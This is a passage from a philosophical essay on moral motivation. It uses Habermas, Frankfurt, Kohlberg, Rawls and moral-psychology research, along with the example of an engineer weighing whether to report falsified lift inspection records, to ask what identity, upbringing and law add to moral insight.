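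The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt was interested in people for whom no such exception comes up. When Martin Luther said that he could do no other, nobody was physically restraining him, and he could have listed plenty of reasons to recant. Frankfurt thought that Luther couldn't bring himself to do it, and he called this kind of inability *volitional necessity*. It differs from compulsion because the person doesn't want to be rid of it. Unlike an addict who wishes he could leave the drug alone, Luther did not wish that he could recant. Frankfurt called an act *unthinkable* for someone who is unable to will it in this sense.

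If the engineer's manager asked her to sign a false record herself, she might find this unthinkable, and then she wouldn't have to resist a temptation to do it. But she could still find it quite easy to keep quiet about somebody else's signature, because silence doesn't require her to do anything in particular. Volitional necessity seems better suited to keeping people from doing wrong than to getting them to speak up.

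A person's identity can also defeat moral insight. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a mother concludes after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and decides to do so. When the time comes, she can't. She still believes adoption would be best, but her identity keeps her from acting on that judgement. Frankfurt never claimed that what people care about most has to be moral, or that they could defend it to anyone else.

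Talk of losing or betraying "the self" may be an exaggeration. The American philosopher J. David Velleman, in *Self to Self*, denies that the expression refers to any single entity. After staying silent, the engineer still has the same memories and friends, and mostly the same plans. Perhaps all she has lost is a description of herself that she was proud of. That isn't much like dying, though people will go to some trouble to avoid it.

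### Exemplars

The American psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon searched for people whose identities were as moral as Blasi's theory describes. For *Some Do Care* (1992), they interviewed 23 Americans whom knowledgeable people had nominated as moral exemplars. The nominators looked for people who had long been committed to moral ideals, acted on them, and were willing to risk their own interests. One exemplar, Suzie Valadez, had spent years feeding and clothing poor families in Ciudad Juárez, across the Mexican border from her home in Texas.

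About half of the exemplars reasoned at Kohlberg's conventional level, so people evidently don't need an advanced theory of justice to devote their lives to others. Most of the exemplars denied being brave and said they had hardly weighed the risks because they couldn't see what else they could have done. Colby and Damon concluded that the exemplars' personal and moral goals had become the same. Feeding children was the life Valadez wanted, so she wasn't sacrificing her own goals to do it.

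These interviews vividly show what a moral identity can be like, but they are weak evidence of how it affects conduct. The nominators chose people whose conduct matched their ideals, so the study could not show that identity makes conduct more consistent. Colby and Damon also had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that many people feel just as strongly about morality but do very little. People recalling a decision thirty years later may also have forgotten how much they hesitated.

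In 2010, the psychologists Lawrence Walker, Jeremy Frimer and William Dunlop published a study comparing 50 Canadians who had received national awards for bravery or for caring for others with 50 similar people who had received none. The award winners did not share one kind of moral personality. Some were unusually devoted to other people and some were unusually thoughtful about principles, but a third group had quite ordinary personalities. A single brave act, such as pulling a driver out of a burning car, may depend less on a person's identity than doing years of unpaid work does.

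### Questionnaires and conduct

Most research on moral identity involves no exemplars. The most popular questionnaire, published by Karl Aquino and Americus Reed in 2002, lists nine traits, such as caring, fair, honest and hardworking. Participants picture someone who has these traits, then rate ten statements. Some statements measure *internalisation*, or how much a person wants to have such traits. The others measure *symbolisation*, or how much she displays them in public, for example through her hobbies or the organisations she joins.

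Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies that measured both moral identity and moral conduct, and found an average correlation of 0.22 between the two. The correlation was about the same whether researchers looked at helping people, refraining from harm or following a professional code.

The figure is nearly the same as the average correlation of about 0.20 between moral *reasoning* and behaviour. Blasi and others turned to identity because reasoning predicted so little of behaviour, but on this evidence identity predicts hardly any more.

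Some of the correlation may arise because people who like to appear good exaggerate both how much they care about honesty and how honestly they behave. In more than half of the studies, participants reported on both, and the average correlation was 0.25. It fell to 0.21 when researchers observed the conduct or asked someone else about it. This drop is small, so exaggeration can't explain most of the correlation. The correlation was only 0.11 in studies that used reaction times instead of questionnaires, or in which researchers reminded participants of their moral identity and observed what they did next. But there were only ten such studies, and a brief reminder may have little effect on someone's sense of who she is.

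The studies' results also varied much more than chance would explain. Those from countries with a more collectivist culture, such as China and South Korea, found an average correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.23 elsewhere. Again there were only ten of them, and the difference was barely detectable. If it is real, Aquino and Reed's nine traits may not cover what people in those countries mean by being good. The wish to be true to oneself may also be a less common motive there than the wish to do right by one's family or group, which would fit Mead's views.

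A correlation of 0.22 doesn't show that Blasi was right to think identity leads people to act on their moral judgements. To test his model, researchers would have to compare people who make the same judgement about the same case, and see whether those with stronger moral identities act on it more often. Someone who cares a lot about being fair may behave better because she notices unfairness that others miss. In that case, her identity improved her judgement but didn't make her more likely to act on it. Good conduct may also strengthen identity, since someone who volunteers every Saturday has reason to think of herself as helpful.

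Moral identity is associated with feelings that might move people to act. Lefebvre and Krettenauer (2019), in *Linking moral identity with moral emotions*, found that people with stronger moral identities tend to have more moral emotions. The average correlation was 0.38 when researchers asked how participants generally feel, and 0.24 when they measured what participants were feeling at the time. The second figure is more relevant to the engineer, who needs the feeling on Monday morning. Her answer about how she generally feels may partly reflect her idea of the sort of person she is.

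Thinking well of oneself might sometimes even make people behave worse. In a 2009 experiment by Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin, participants wrote a story about themselves and then had a chance to give to charity. Those who had to use flattering words such as "kind" and "generous" gave about a fifth as much as those who had to use words such as "selfish" and "mean". The researchers called this *moral licensing*, the idea that people who have confirmed their own goodness feel entitled to relax. But the experiment was small, and Irene Blanken and her colleagues could not reproduce the result in three attempts. Ferguson (2024) reviews the wider research on whether a first moral or immoral act changes what people do next, including evidence about consistency as well as licensing. The engineer, who has reported false records twice before, could see those reports as a standard to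 live up to or as a reason to leave it to somebody else this time.

### Is she thinking of the passengers or of herself?

If the engineer reports the records to keep thinking of herself as honest, she seems to be using the passengers to protect her self-image. The psychologist Larry Nucci argues, against Blasi, that people do not act morally in order to stay consistent with themselves. He acknowledges that this conflicts with parts of a book he wrote three years earlier. He objects that Blasi separates moral judgement from moral motivation and then needs the self to connect them. On such a view, seeing that a child might get hurt doesn't move anyone until she also thinks about what kind of person would ignore it.

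This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to combine Blasi's model with Kant's idea of autonomy. If the engineer's motive comes entirely from her wish for self-consistency, moral insight doesn't motivate her, and her good conduct depends on her happening to have a flattering self-image that she wants to protect.

Blasi's defenders can reply that the objection confuses what a person cares about with the fact that she is the one who cares. A father who sits up all night with a sick child is doing something central to who he is, but he is thinking about the child. His identity consists largely of caring about her, and he doesn't need a further wish to be a caring father. In the same way, the engineer's identity may consist partly of giving great weight to the passengers' safety. That identity then strengthens the moral reason without adding a selfish one. Habermas needs this kind of support,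 since he thinks that insight has some force of its own and only wants to know what supports it.

That reply fits only some people. Suppose the engineer decides to report, but hears on Sunday night that a colleague has already done it. She will be relieved if she cares about the passengers. If she feels cheated, she was at least partly attached to being the one who spoke up. Most people would probably feel a little of both.

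In the questionnaires, internalisation generally predicts moral conduct better than symbolisation does, which is weak evidence against the view that people behave well mainly to be seen doing so. But the symbolisation items concern things like clothes and reading matter, and a person can care intensely about her reputation without showing it in those ways. Internalisation doesn't rule out vanity either, since someone can want very much to be kind because she likes to think of herself as kind.

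### Loyal to the wrong thing

The colleague who signed the records may also have a strong identity. He thinks of himself as a man who looks after his mates, and he would find it unthinkable to give the regulator a name. He could read Aquino and Reed's list of traits and sincerely say that he wants to be helpful, generous and kind. If identity makes people stick to their principles, it does so whether or not those principles are good.

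A person's sense of identity can also help them keep doing wrong. In October 1943, Heinrich Himmler told SS generals that their men had stood among heaps of corpses and had remained decent, apart from some exceptions he blamed on human weakness. He was appealing to their sense of who they were in order to keep them killing. A guard with a less settled identity might have been easier to dissuade from killing.

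Habermas could answer that none of these people has an *ego* identity. Both the colleague and the SS men take their idea of themselves from a group, and a person with an ego identity can question her group's norms in the light of principles. This is a fair reply about the concept, but it means that moral insight has to correct the identity before the identity can support the insight. A fanatic can also break with his family, friends and country for the sake of a principle, and to him, his steadfastness may feel just like Luther's.

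People seem better protected when they are willing to let others change their minds. Virginia Durr, one of Colby and Damon's exemplars, grew up in segregated Alabama and accepted its rules. At Wellesley College in Massachusetts, she learned that she would have to eat at the same table as a Black student or leave. She was appalled but stayed, and later spent decades campaigning for civil rights in the South. If her identity at nineteen had been firm enough to make eating at that table unthinkable, she would have gone home.

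### Who I want to be

Habermas separates the moral question of what people owe each other from the ethical question of who someone wants to be. If the engineer reports because she couldn't bear to be a person who kept quiet, her answer to the ethical question seems to motivate her to do what is right. Habermas's theory would then depend on a view of the good life after all.

Habermas addresses this difficulty in the first essay of *The Future of Human Nature* by turning to the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. Kierkegaard thought that Socrates had overlooked the will, and that people who do wrong often understand perfectly well what is right but refuse to do it. In *Either/Or* (1843), Kierkegaard describes a man who stops drifting from one mood to the next, takes responsibility for his whole past, repents of some of it, and becomes the author of his own life. Such a person cares deeply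 about whether he acts on what he knows, because his life as a whole is at stake.

Habermas likes this account because it concerns *how* someone lives, without prescribing a career, a family or a set of tastes. A nun and an atheist can both take responsibility for their lives in this way. Kierkegaard thought that nobody could do this without depending on God. Habermas replaces God with shared language, which no individual controls. He takes from Mead the idea that people become selves through this language. He also concedes that if a theory of justice includes no ethics, its proponents can only hope that upbringing and political life will be favourable to it.

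But a purely formal ideal may have too little content to help. The colleague who signed the records could take full responsibility for his past, regret the parts he regrets, and resolve to be a loyal mate until he dies. Kierkegaard's God would have objected, but a purely formal ideal doesn't rule this out. To get from "I must be myself" to "I must answer to the passengers", the engineer needs an identity that already includes them. And as Forst argued, she owes them safe lifts whatever her identity, so it can help her fulfil the duty but can't be its source.

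Nearly 80 per cent of the exemplars traced their moral commitments to religious faith, which suggests that the missing content often comes from religion. In their lives, doing right and living well belonged together. Habermas thinks people lost this unity when they stopped justifying their norms by religion, and he admits that discourse ethics cannot defend the full moral content of religious intuitions. He had sought a similar unity in 1974, when he described ego identity as a freedom that aims to reconcile being worthy of happiness with being happy.

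A society whose members disagree about the good life can't prescribe one of these identities to everybody. It doesn't have to if people can accept the same norm for shared reasons and draw the strength to follow it from different sources. One engineer might report because of her faith, and another because her father was a miner and taught her what happens when inspectors lie.

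## What does upbringing add, and is the resulting motive still autonomous?

The miner's daughter heard about lying inspectors long before she could have tested a norm with (U). Her father gave her information she could have found in a newspaper, but he also got her to care about it. Habermas counts upbringing among the supports of moral insight because he thinks the caring doesn't come automatically with the information. If he is right, there should be children who know that something is wrong and are not yet moved by it.

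### The happy victimizer

In 1988 Gertrud Nunner-Winkler, a German sociologist who had worked with Habermas, and the psychologist Beate Sodian published three experiments with young children. They told stories in which a child, for example, takes someone's sweets or pushes someone off a swing, and asked how the wrongdoer felt afterwards. Among four-year-olds, 74 per cent expected the wrongdoer to feel good, compared with 40 per cent of six-year-olds and 10 per cent of eight-year-olds (Nunner-Winkler and Sodian, 2020, *Moral Emotions and Moral Motivation Beyond Childhood*). Psychologists now call young children's expectation that wrongdoers feel good the *happy victimizer* phenomenon.

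The younger children knew the rules and had at least the beginnings of moral insight. *Happy Victimizing in Emerging Adulthood* (Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko, 2020) describes an experiment in which the researchers checked whether each child knew that taking the sweets was not allowed before asking about feelings. The children also expected a bystander to be upset at seeing someone hurt. *The Development of Moral Emotion Expectancies and the Happy Victimizer Phenomenon* (Krettenauer, Malti and Sokol, 2008) reports other research suggesting that children of three or four already object to such acts because they harm the victim, and not just because an adult forbids them.

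Because the children might have simply given the first cheerful answer that occurred to them, the psychologists Arsenio and Kramer pressed them to say whether the wrongdoer might feel anything else. Eventually 66 per cent of six-year-olds and 88 per cent of eight-year-olds mentioned a bad feeling, but most four-year-olds stuck to happiness even when the researchers drew their attention to the sad victim. Monika Keller and her colleagues asked children to imagine doing the deed themselves. This made their answers less cheerful, but more than half of the five- and six-year-olds still said they would feel good. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, 99 per cent of children's answers were that the misdeed was not okay. Yet when the researchers asked the children how they would feel as the wrongdoer, 42 per cent of the answers were positive and 40 per cent negative.

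### From preschool to the age of 23

Nunner-Winkler also worked on a study in Munich that followed about 200 children from preschool into adulthood. She wanted to measure moral motivation, which Malti, Gummerum and colleagues (2009) define as readiness to follow a moral rule one understands to be valid, even when it conflicts with other desires.

At 18 and again at 23, participants heard stories about temptation. In one, they had promised to keep a bicycle for a buyer at a reduced price, and then a second customer offered the full price. Interviewers asked what they would do, how they would feel, and how they would feel if someone did the same to them. A person who expected to enjoy the profit as seller but to be indignant as buyer got a low rating for moral motivation. Between 18 and 23, the share of participants rated low fell from about 26 to 18 per cent, and the share rated high rose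 from 40 to 47 per cent.

Nearly all children know basic moral rules before they start school, but young adults still differ widely in how much those rules matter to them. In *Prozesse moralischen Lernens und Entlernens*, Nunner-Winkler (2009) rejects the classical models in which people acquire morality in one unified process.

Moral motivation was also not very stable. Ratings at 18 and 23 correlated at 0.36. Between 9 and 18 the correlation was −0.21, so children who had more often expected wrongdoers to feel bad were slightly less motivated nine years later. This may be partly because the measure changed from a simple question about feelings to a long interview. Low motivation was also more common among young men who identified strongly with being male, and participants saw the typical man as assertive, shrewd and unwilling to admit weakness.

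In *Moral emotion attributions and personality traits as long-term predictors of antisocial conduct*, Krettenauer, Asendorpf and Nunner-Winkler tested whether such answers are related to conduct in 143 of the Munich participants. At 23, the participants told interviewers how often they dodged fares, drove after drinking, bullied or stole, and how many criminal charges they had faced since turning 18. Their childhood answers to the stories did not predict this conduct, but their answers at 18 did, even after the researchers allowed for how agreeable and conscientious they were.

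A meta-analysis of 42 studies, with more than 8,000 participants aged 4 to 20, nevertheless found a link between expected feelings and conduct at every age. The link was strongest when participants said how they themselves would feel and the conduct was antisocial, but even then it was equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.24, much the same as for moral identity in adults. The two findings are compatible, because a seven-year-old who expects to enjoy taking other people's things may be rougher than his classmates now but no more likely than they are to dodge fares at 23.

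### What do the answers measure?

Nunner-Winkler thinks that young children first know moral norms from the outside, as someone might know the rules of a club she hasn't joined. But a four-year-old may just believe that people are happy when they get what they want, as the child in the story did by getting the swing. Children generally can't explain how someone could feel two opposite things at once until they are about eight.

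Children seem able to feel guilt much earlier than they attribute it to others. Researchers have observed guilt in two-year-olds and found that it affects how they treat others. A four-year-old could therefore feel terrible about pushing someone and still tell an interviewer that pushers are happy. Bryan Sokol has proposed that children lack an understanding of choice. In his studies, the children who said the wrongdoer would have mixed feelings also tended to do well on tests of whether they understood that two people can interpret the same thing differently. He thinks they have grasped that the wrongdoer could have put the other child before his own wishes.

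The younger children may be right about some wrongdoers. Nicole Ruedy and her colleagues found that adults expected cheating to make them feel guilty, but that those who cheated felt better than those who didn't.

Children's growing understanding of emotions explains well why their answers change rapidly between ages four and eight. It explains less well why 18-year-olds, who understand mixed feelings, still give different answers, or why those answers predict what they will do. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian now say that this explanation is compatible with one based on motivation, because an immature understanding of feelings can itself affect what a child is moved to do. They also warn against counting every adult who expects to feel good after a misdeed as a happy victimizer. In one study of 233 students, 77 per cent approved of one of the misdeeds, so they were being consistent if they expected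 to feel fine about it. Among adults who accept the rule, at most about 10 per cent expect someone who breaks it to feel only good.

These studies don't show that four-year-olds are indifferent to rules. The Munich study gives Habermas stronger support, because its participants had all known for years that promises matter but differed widely in whether they would keep one.

### Internalised punishment

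According to one old explanation, norms come to motivate people because children internalise their parents' sanctions. Freud thought that a child who fears losing her parents' love adopts their prohibitions and later punishes herself with guilt. Behaviourists thought, more simply, that a child whose parents have often punished an act becomes anxious whenever she is about to repeat it.

When children expect a wrongdoer to feel bad, they usually say it is because the act was wrong and hardly ever mention punishment. But expectations also depend on who is watching. If an authority figure sees the misdeed, people more often expect the wrongdoer to feel fear than guilt or sadness. When an onlooker misunderstood what was happening and approved, up to 40 per cent of adolescents and college students expected a wrongdoer who had profited to be happy. So even adults seem to judge partly by how onlookers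 react.

If children really internalised sanctions, those sanctions should affect their behaviour in every situation. In the 1920s the American psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave children many opportunities to cheat, and found that cheating in one situation did not predict cheating in another well. The encyclopedia article *Moral Development* concludes that there is no distinct conscience based on guilt, only the general processes by which people learn from and control each other.

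A 1965 experiment by Jonathan Freedman suggests that severe threats are a bad way to make a norm last. He told boys not to play with an attractive toy robot, then left the room. He had threatened some of them severely and others mildly, and nearly all obeyed. Weeks later, a different experimenter let them play with whatever they liked. Most of the boys who had heard the severe threat now played with the robot, but only about a third of the others did. The mildly threatened boys could not explain their obedience by fear, so they had apparently come to see it as their own decision, although nobody had given them a good reason to leave the robot alone.

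### Pointing to the victim

The psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways parents discipline children. They can use their power, by punishing or threatening. They can withdraw their love, for example by refusing to speak to the child. Or they can use what he called *induction*, which means pointing out how the child's action has affected someone else. A father who says "He's crying because you pushed him, so help him up" is using induction.

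Hoffman thought that induction works by using the child's existing ability to feel distress at another person's distress. The father directs her attention to the crying boy and tells her that she made him cry, and her distress turns into guilt. After hundreds of such episodes, she connects the thought of hurting someone with this guilt before she acts. Hoffman added that she will tend to remember what her father told her but forget that it came from him, so she experiences the norm as her own. Hoffman thought some pressure was necessary, because a child who has just won a toy has little wish to listen. But if the pressure frightens her badly, she thinks about what will happen to her rather than about the boy.

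In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that middle-class seventh-graders whose mothers relied on induction tended to show more guilt and to judge misdeeds less by whether anyone would get caught. The pattern was much weaker in poorer families, and fathers' methods made little difference. These correlations don't show that induction caused the difference, since a child who is already considerate is easier to reason with. Daniel (2014) cites a finding by Nazan Aksan and Grazyna Kochanska that early moral emotions predicted how far children later internalised rules. This fits Hoffman's proposal that the feeling comes before the norm, but it doesn't show that parents can produce either by explaining things.

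Hoffman recognised that empathy favours people who are nearby or familiar, as when the engineer sympathises with her lunch companion. A child therefore also needs to learn to consider how things look to people she will never meet.

### Kohlberg's stages and his schools

Kohlberg's theory of moral development is about how people learn to do this. He thought that a child moves to the next stage when she meets conflicts that her present reasoning can't resolve and has to consider them from other people's positions. The order is the same for everyone. In a study that followed 58 American boys for twenty years, hardly anyone skipped a stage or fell back. Few reached stage 5, and the researchers dropped stage 6 from their scoring manual because none of the boys had reached it.

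Kohlberg's theory is about judgement, and at first he saw little need for a separate theory of motivation. In a lecture published in 1970 he agreed with Plato that a person who knows the good chooses the good. If so, schools only had to improve pupils' reasoning, and his student Moshe Blatt showed that classroom discussions of dilemmas could do that.

Kohlberg came to think that pupils also need a community whose norms they help to make and enforce. In 1974 he helped to set up the Cluster School, a small democratic school within a public high school in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He called this kind of school a *just community*. Students and teachers each had one vote at a weekly meeting, where they set rules on matters such as skipping classes, drugs and theft. When someone stole nine dollars from a student's purse, the members agreed that if the thief didn't return the money, each would pay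 fifteen cents to replace it. By making the theft everyone's responsibility, they took the step Kohlberg was then trying to explain, from judging that something is right to judging that it is up to oneself to do it.

Nunner-Winkler and Sodian summarise findings that participants in just communities feel more bound by norms they have freely agreed to, feel more responsible for their classmates, and are more willing to help them. These results are encouraging, but the American students had chosen to attend unusual schools, and much of the evidence consists of what they said they would do.

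It is also unclear which part of the just community changes what students do. A student might stop stealing because she has helped to work out why theft is unfair, or because she fears the disapproval of sixty people she sees every day. Kohlberg relied on open argument to keep fear of disapproval from replacing moral understanding, though a shy fifteen-year-old at her first meeting would probably have trouble telling the two apart.

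### Rawls on love, trust and fairness

The American philosopher John Rawls drew on Kohlberg and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but made affection much more important. He described how people acquire a sense of justice in three steps:

1. **Love.** If the family is just and the parents openly love the child, she comes to love and trust them. She accepts their rules because they are her parents' rules, and feels guilty when she breaks them.
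2. **Trust.** Later she takes part in a team, a school or a workplace. If its arrangements are fair and the others visibly do their share, she grows attached to them and wants to do hers.
3. **Fair cooperation.** Finally she sees that she and the people she cares about benefit from just institutions. She then becomes attached to the principles of justice themselves, and feels guilty about wronging people with whom she has no personal tie.

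At each step, people return the goodwill they receive. A child who is loved loves in return, and an apprentice whose workmates check their share of the lifts properly will want to do the same with hers. Rawls thought that creatures who answered kindness with hatred could hardly have developed cooperation.

This account explains how someone could come to care about passengers she doesn't know, which empathy alone doesn't explain well. But each step depends on a condition that may not be met. An apprentice whose first workmates signed for inspections they never made may learn at the second step that only a fool actually does them. Rawls's theory of how a sense of justice grows in a just society is plausible, and it implies that people in unjust societies will acquire one less reliably.

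### Tugendhat's inner sanction

In each of these accounts, other people give the child a motive before she can judge whether it is a good one. Ernst Tugendhat thought that sanctions also make a moral "must" intelligible. If someone says you must take the 8.15 train, you can ask what will happen if you don't, and the answer is that you will miss your meeting. A motorist who must not park on the pavement will be fined if he does. But people who break a moral norm often face no such consequence, so Tugendhat concluded that the sanction has to be internal, the loss of self-respect. The engineer wants to be someone others can respect as a member of the moral community, and when she keeps quiet she knows they would be right to be indignant with her.

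Tugendhat's theory implies that the moral "must" depends on a wish to belong. A man who never acquired this wish has no self-respect of the relevant kind to lose, and Tugendhat accepted that nobody could argue him into wanting to belong.

Habermas's objection that guilt presupposes a norm one already accepts also applies to self-respect, since the engineer won't despise herself for breaking a rule she considers pointless. In *Justification and Application* he also accuses Tugendhat of confusing how a conscience arises with why norms are valid. Habermas agrees that children internalise their parents' and group's sanctions, as Huck Finn did. But to find out whether a norm is valid, we have to look at the reasons for it, not at how people came to accept it.

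This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that guilt makes a norm valid, but Tugendhat didn't quite think that. He had a separate test for whether a norm is justified: it must be equally good for everyone. He used the sanction to explain what "you must" adds to "there are good reasons to". Habermas answers that "you must" adds nothing, because a duty binds people through the reasons for it. But those reasons may hardly move anyone.

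### Would she still want to report?

The distinction between genesis and validity doesn't settle the question about motivation, because the origin of a motive may tell us a good deal about what the motive is, even though the origin of a belief makes no difference to whether it is true. Suppose the engineer reports because, at the back of her mind, she is still afraid of her father. The norm is no less valid, and Habermas's reply to Tugendhat still holds. But she is acting out of fear of her father rather than because of the danger to the passengers, and this isn't what Kant meant by giving oneself a law.

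The example of the pupil who learned her multiplication tables from the teacher with the cane suggests how training and insight could be compatible. As an adult she multiplies correctly when nobody is threatening her, and she can correct her old teacher if he makes a mistake. The threats helped to produce an ability that no longer depends on them. Similarly, the engineer's upbringing could have made her responsive to moral reasons, even though she responds to the reasons themselves and not to her upbringing.

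We can find out whether it has by testing her motive, much as we used the second logbook to test her guilt, but this time we change her view of the norm instead of the facts about her colleagues. Suppose she learns that modern lifts monitor themselves and that manual inspections now cause more accidents than they prevent. The norm of reporting missed inspections would then no longer serve a purpose, and if her wish to report depended on her judgement, it should fade.

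We shouldn't expect the feeling to disappear at once. A woman whose parents taught her never to work on a Sunday may decide at thirty that there is no good reason for the rule, and still feel uneasy at forty when she irons a shirt that day. If her unease is guilt, it contradicts Habermas's claim that people feel guilty only about breaking norms they take to be valid. But she doesn't treat it as a reason to stop ironing, so her actions follow her judgement even though some of her feelings don't. If she put the iron away every time and could not say why, her actions would no longer follow her judgement.

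The test also distinguishes insight from the feeling that a motive is one's own. Freedman's mildly threatened boys probably felt they had chosen to leave the robot alone. Whether they were acting on a reason depends on what they would have done if someone had pointed out that there was no reason to leave it alone.

The test can go wrong if the engineer's fears shape her judgement. If she decides that the norm is unjustified because she is dreading Monday, her wish to report may well fade with her belief in the norm. Her motive then passes the test, but only because she has deceived herself. The test must therefore require that she changed her mind for reasons she could give to the passengers.

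Fanatics are a harder case. Suppose a boy's parents teach him to treat every doubt about the family's code as treason. He may still meet the condition that he would stop following the code if he came to think it unjustified. But he never will think so, because his parents have trained him not to listen to objections, and we would hardly call him autonomous. So autonomy also requires an upbringing that leaves a person able to discover when a norm is unjustified.

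This gives parents and teachers a reason to prefer some methods to others. *On the Epistemic Grounds of Moral Discourse and Moral Education* (Okshevsky, 2004) interprets Habermas as holding that moral maturity consists mainly in learning to hold moral beliefs for reasons, and much less in adopting particular values. Induction helps because a child can check what her father tells her by looking at the boy who is crying, whereas "because I say so" gives her nothing to check. A school meeting where she can vote against a rule and hear how others answer her objection helps in the same way as induction.

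Rawls suggested something similar when he called moral education in a just society "education for autonomy". He thought people in such a society could learn how they acquired their sense of justice and still endorse it. Suppose the miner taught his daughter to care about inspections by taking her to see the names on a memorial to men who died in his pit. Knowing this gives her no reason to care less. But if she discovers that he invented the disaster to make her obedient, she has to ask what else supports her belief that inspections matter.

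Even with the best upbringing, the engineer didn't choose her readiness to be moved by reasons. Kant saw this difficulty and asked in his lectures on education, "How do I cultivate freedom under constraint?" An externalist will say that this readiness is simply a desire her parents gave her. Habermas can answer that people don't choose their first language either, but can still use it to disagree with those who taught it to them.

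## What do law and other institutions add?

The engineer may have had an excellent upbringing and still work for a company where nobody reports anything. Hegel would have expected her to struggle there. He thought that a morality consisting only of "oughts" was impotent, because it did not explain how people would come to do what they ought.

Habermas (1988), in *Morality and Ethical Life*, quotes a passage from Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) about a person who cares only about pure duty. She sees occasions to act but has no assurance that she will succeed or be satisfied. It strikes her as unjust that someone who doesn't care about morality may happen to find fulfilment in the same situation. The engineer might feel the same if the company promoted the colleague who signed the false records.

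Hegel's remedy was ethical life. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1820) he says that people in a good society rarely have to puzzle over their duties, because they can follow the well-known rules of their position in the family, at work and in the state. Following these rules becomes a habit, or second nature. Hegel also thought that trade corporations gave their members an honour that they kept by doing their work properly. An engineer in such a corporation would want her colleagues' respect, and would earn it by reporting any false records she found.

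But the engineer's crew also has customs, and one is that nobody reports a workmate. She would earn her colleagues' respect by keeping quiet. Hegel could answer that only the customs of a rational society count as ethical life in his sense. That is a fair answer, but it means she can't tell which customs to trust just by seeing which ones people follow, and needs a test like (U) to do so.

### A form of life that meets morality halfway

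Habermas accepts part of Hegel's objection. He denies that discourse ethics separates duty from inclination as sharply as Kant did, since people bring their needs into the discussion and may discover that they had misunderstood them. But he admits that people who test a norm have to set aside their actual motives and institutions, and so may justify a norm that nobody is disposed to follow. He concludes that any universalistic morality, meaning one whose norms hold for everyone, depends on "a form of life that meets it halfway".

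Habermas says that moral insights remain *ineffective*, though no less valid, without social support. Part of that support is an upbringing that gives children a conscience and an identity that doesn't depend entirely on their group. Political and social institutions must also already embody some postconventional ideas about law and morality. A country whose courts treat the owner of a lift company and its youngest apprentice as equals partly meets this institutional condition.

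If universalistic morality thrives only where institutions already embody it, it is hard to see how anyone built those institutions. Habermas credits the efforts and sacrifices of social and political movements, which over two or three centuries helped turn basic rights from a philosopher's idea into law. Some people must therefore have acted on moral insight when their society still gave them little support.

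This doesn't refute Habermas, because the people in those movements supported each other. British campaigners against the slave trade had Quaker meetings, local committees and a boycott of slave-grown sugar that families kept up together. A small group can be enough of an institution for people to act on their insight, and they may then create larger institutions that help people with less courage. But these movements do suggest that we should read "depends" as a matter of degree.

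### Three burdens

In the third chapter of *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas argues that a morality of principles places heavy demands on individuals, and that law can relieve them of some of these demands.

One burden is working out what morality requires. (U) tests norms but doesn't supply them, so people have to judge for themselves which norms are justified and which one fits the case. Legislatures and courts settle many of these questions for everybody. A statute might require a mechanic to inspect each lift every six months, and anyone who finds a false record to tell the regulator within seven days. On Monday morning the engineer found it easy to believe that waiting until next week would be more sensible, and a seven-day limit would have made that much harder to believe.

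Another burden is finding the will to act. A person who has reached a moral judgement may have to act on it against her own interests, relying only on her conscience. The state can change those interests with penalties. If the manager would have to pay heavy damages for sacking the engineer, she has less to fear from him, and he doesn't need great virtue to keep her on.

Finally, some duties are impossible to fulfil alone. Habermas's example is famine. Few people would deny that we ought to save strangers from starving, but one person can't move food and medicine across a continent. Someone has to set up organisations and give people in them definite tasks. The engineer faces a similar problem on a smaller scale. She can write a report, but she can't close a lift, test its cables, or check the several hundred other lifts the company maintains.

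Each kind of relief can go wrong. If the law requires employees to report only to their manager, the engineer may think she has done her duty once she has told her manager, who ordered the false records. If a company appoints a safety officer, he can hardly doubt that he is responsible for acting, but everyone else has a good excuse for thinking that they aren't. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by giving the duty to whoever finds the false record.

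In an article that looks back on his book *Between Facts and Norms* and shares its main title, Habermas (1999) describes law as a complement to a weak morality that is otherwise rooted only in individual consciences. He adds that conscience usually works well only between people who meet face to face, whereas coercive law works far beyond that. The engineer, for example, sympathises more easily with her lunch companion than with passengers she can't easily picture, and a legal duty to report would protect those passengers.

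### Respect or prudence

Kant used the word *legality* for conduct that conforms to a law, whatever the motive. Habermas holds that modern law requires nothing more. A mechanic may inspect a lift because she is worried about a fine or because she thinks the law is justified, and the regulator is not entitled to ask about her motive.

But Habermas adds that people must be *able* to obey a law out of respect for it, which they can do only if it is legitimate. For him, a law is legitimate if citizens could agree to it in a fair process of argument and bargaining. They can then see themselves as having written the law as well as being bound by it. A dictator's decree with the same wording and penalties would give the worried mechanic the same reason to obey, but the other mechanic would no longer have hers.

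Law therefore leaves room for autonomy without requiring anyone to exercise it. This is an attractive way to combine Kant's idea of self-legislation with the view that moral insight can do little unaided. Leaving this room is also practical, because if everybody obeyed only from prudence, the authorities would have to monitor everybody and be monitored themselves.

### Does protection change what people report?

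Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, name three things that discourage employees from going to a regulator: many have never heard of its programme, some doubt that anyone will investigate, and some fear retaliation. These obstacles closely match Habermas's burdens, although the researchers were writing about American workplaces, not discourse ethics.

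Most of the evidence concerns retaliation. The US Department of Labor's *Why Whistleblowers Matter* (2023) defines retaliation as any adverse action that could discourage a reasonable employee from speaking out. That definition would cover moving the engineer to permanent night shifts as well as sacking her. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces 25 statutes that forbid retaliation.

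A right may do little if employers can ignore it cheaply. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, point out that American workers have had a federal right to complain about dangerous conditions since 1970, but employers face no fines for violating it. In a 1990 government report, fewer than 10 per cent of OSHA inspectors said workers could definitely use this right without fear of retaliation.

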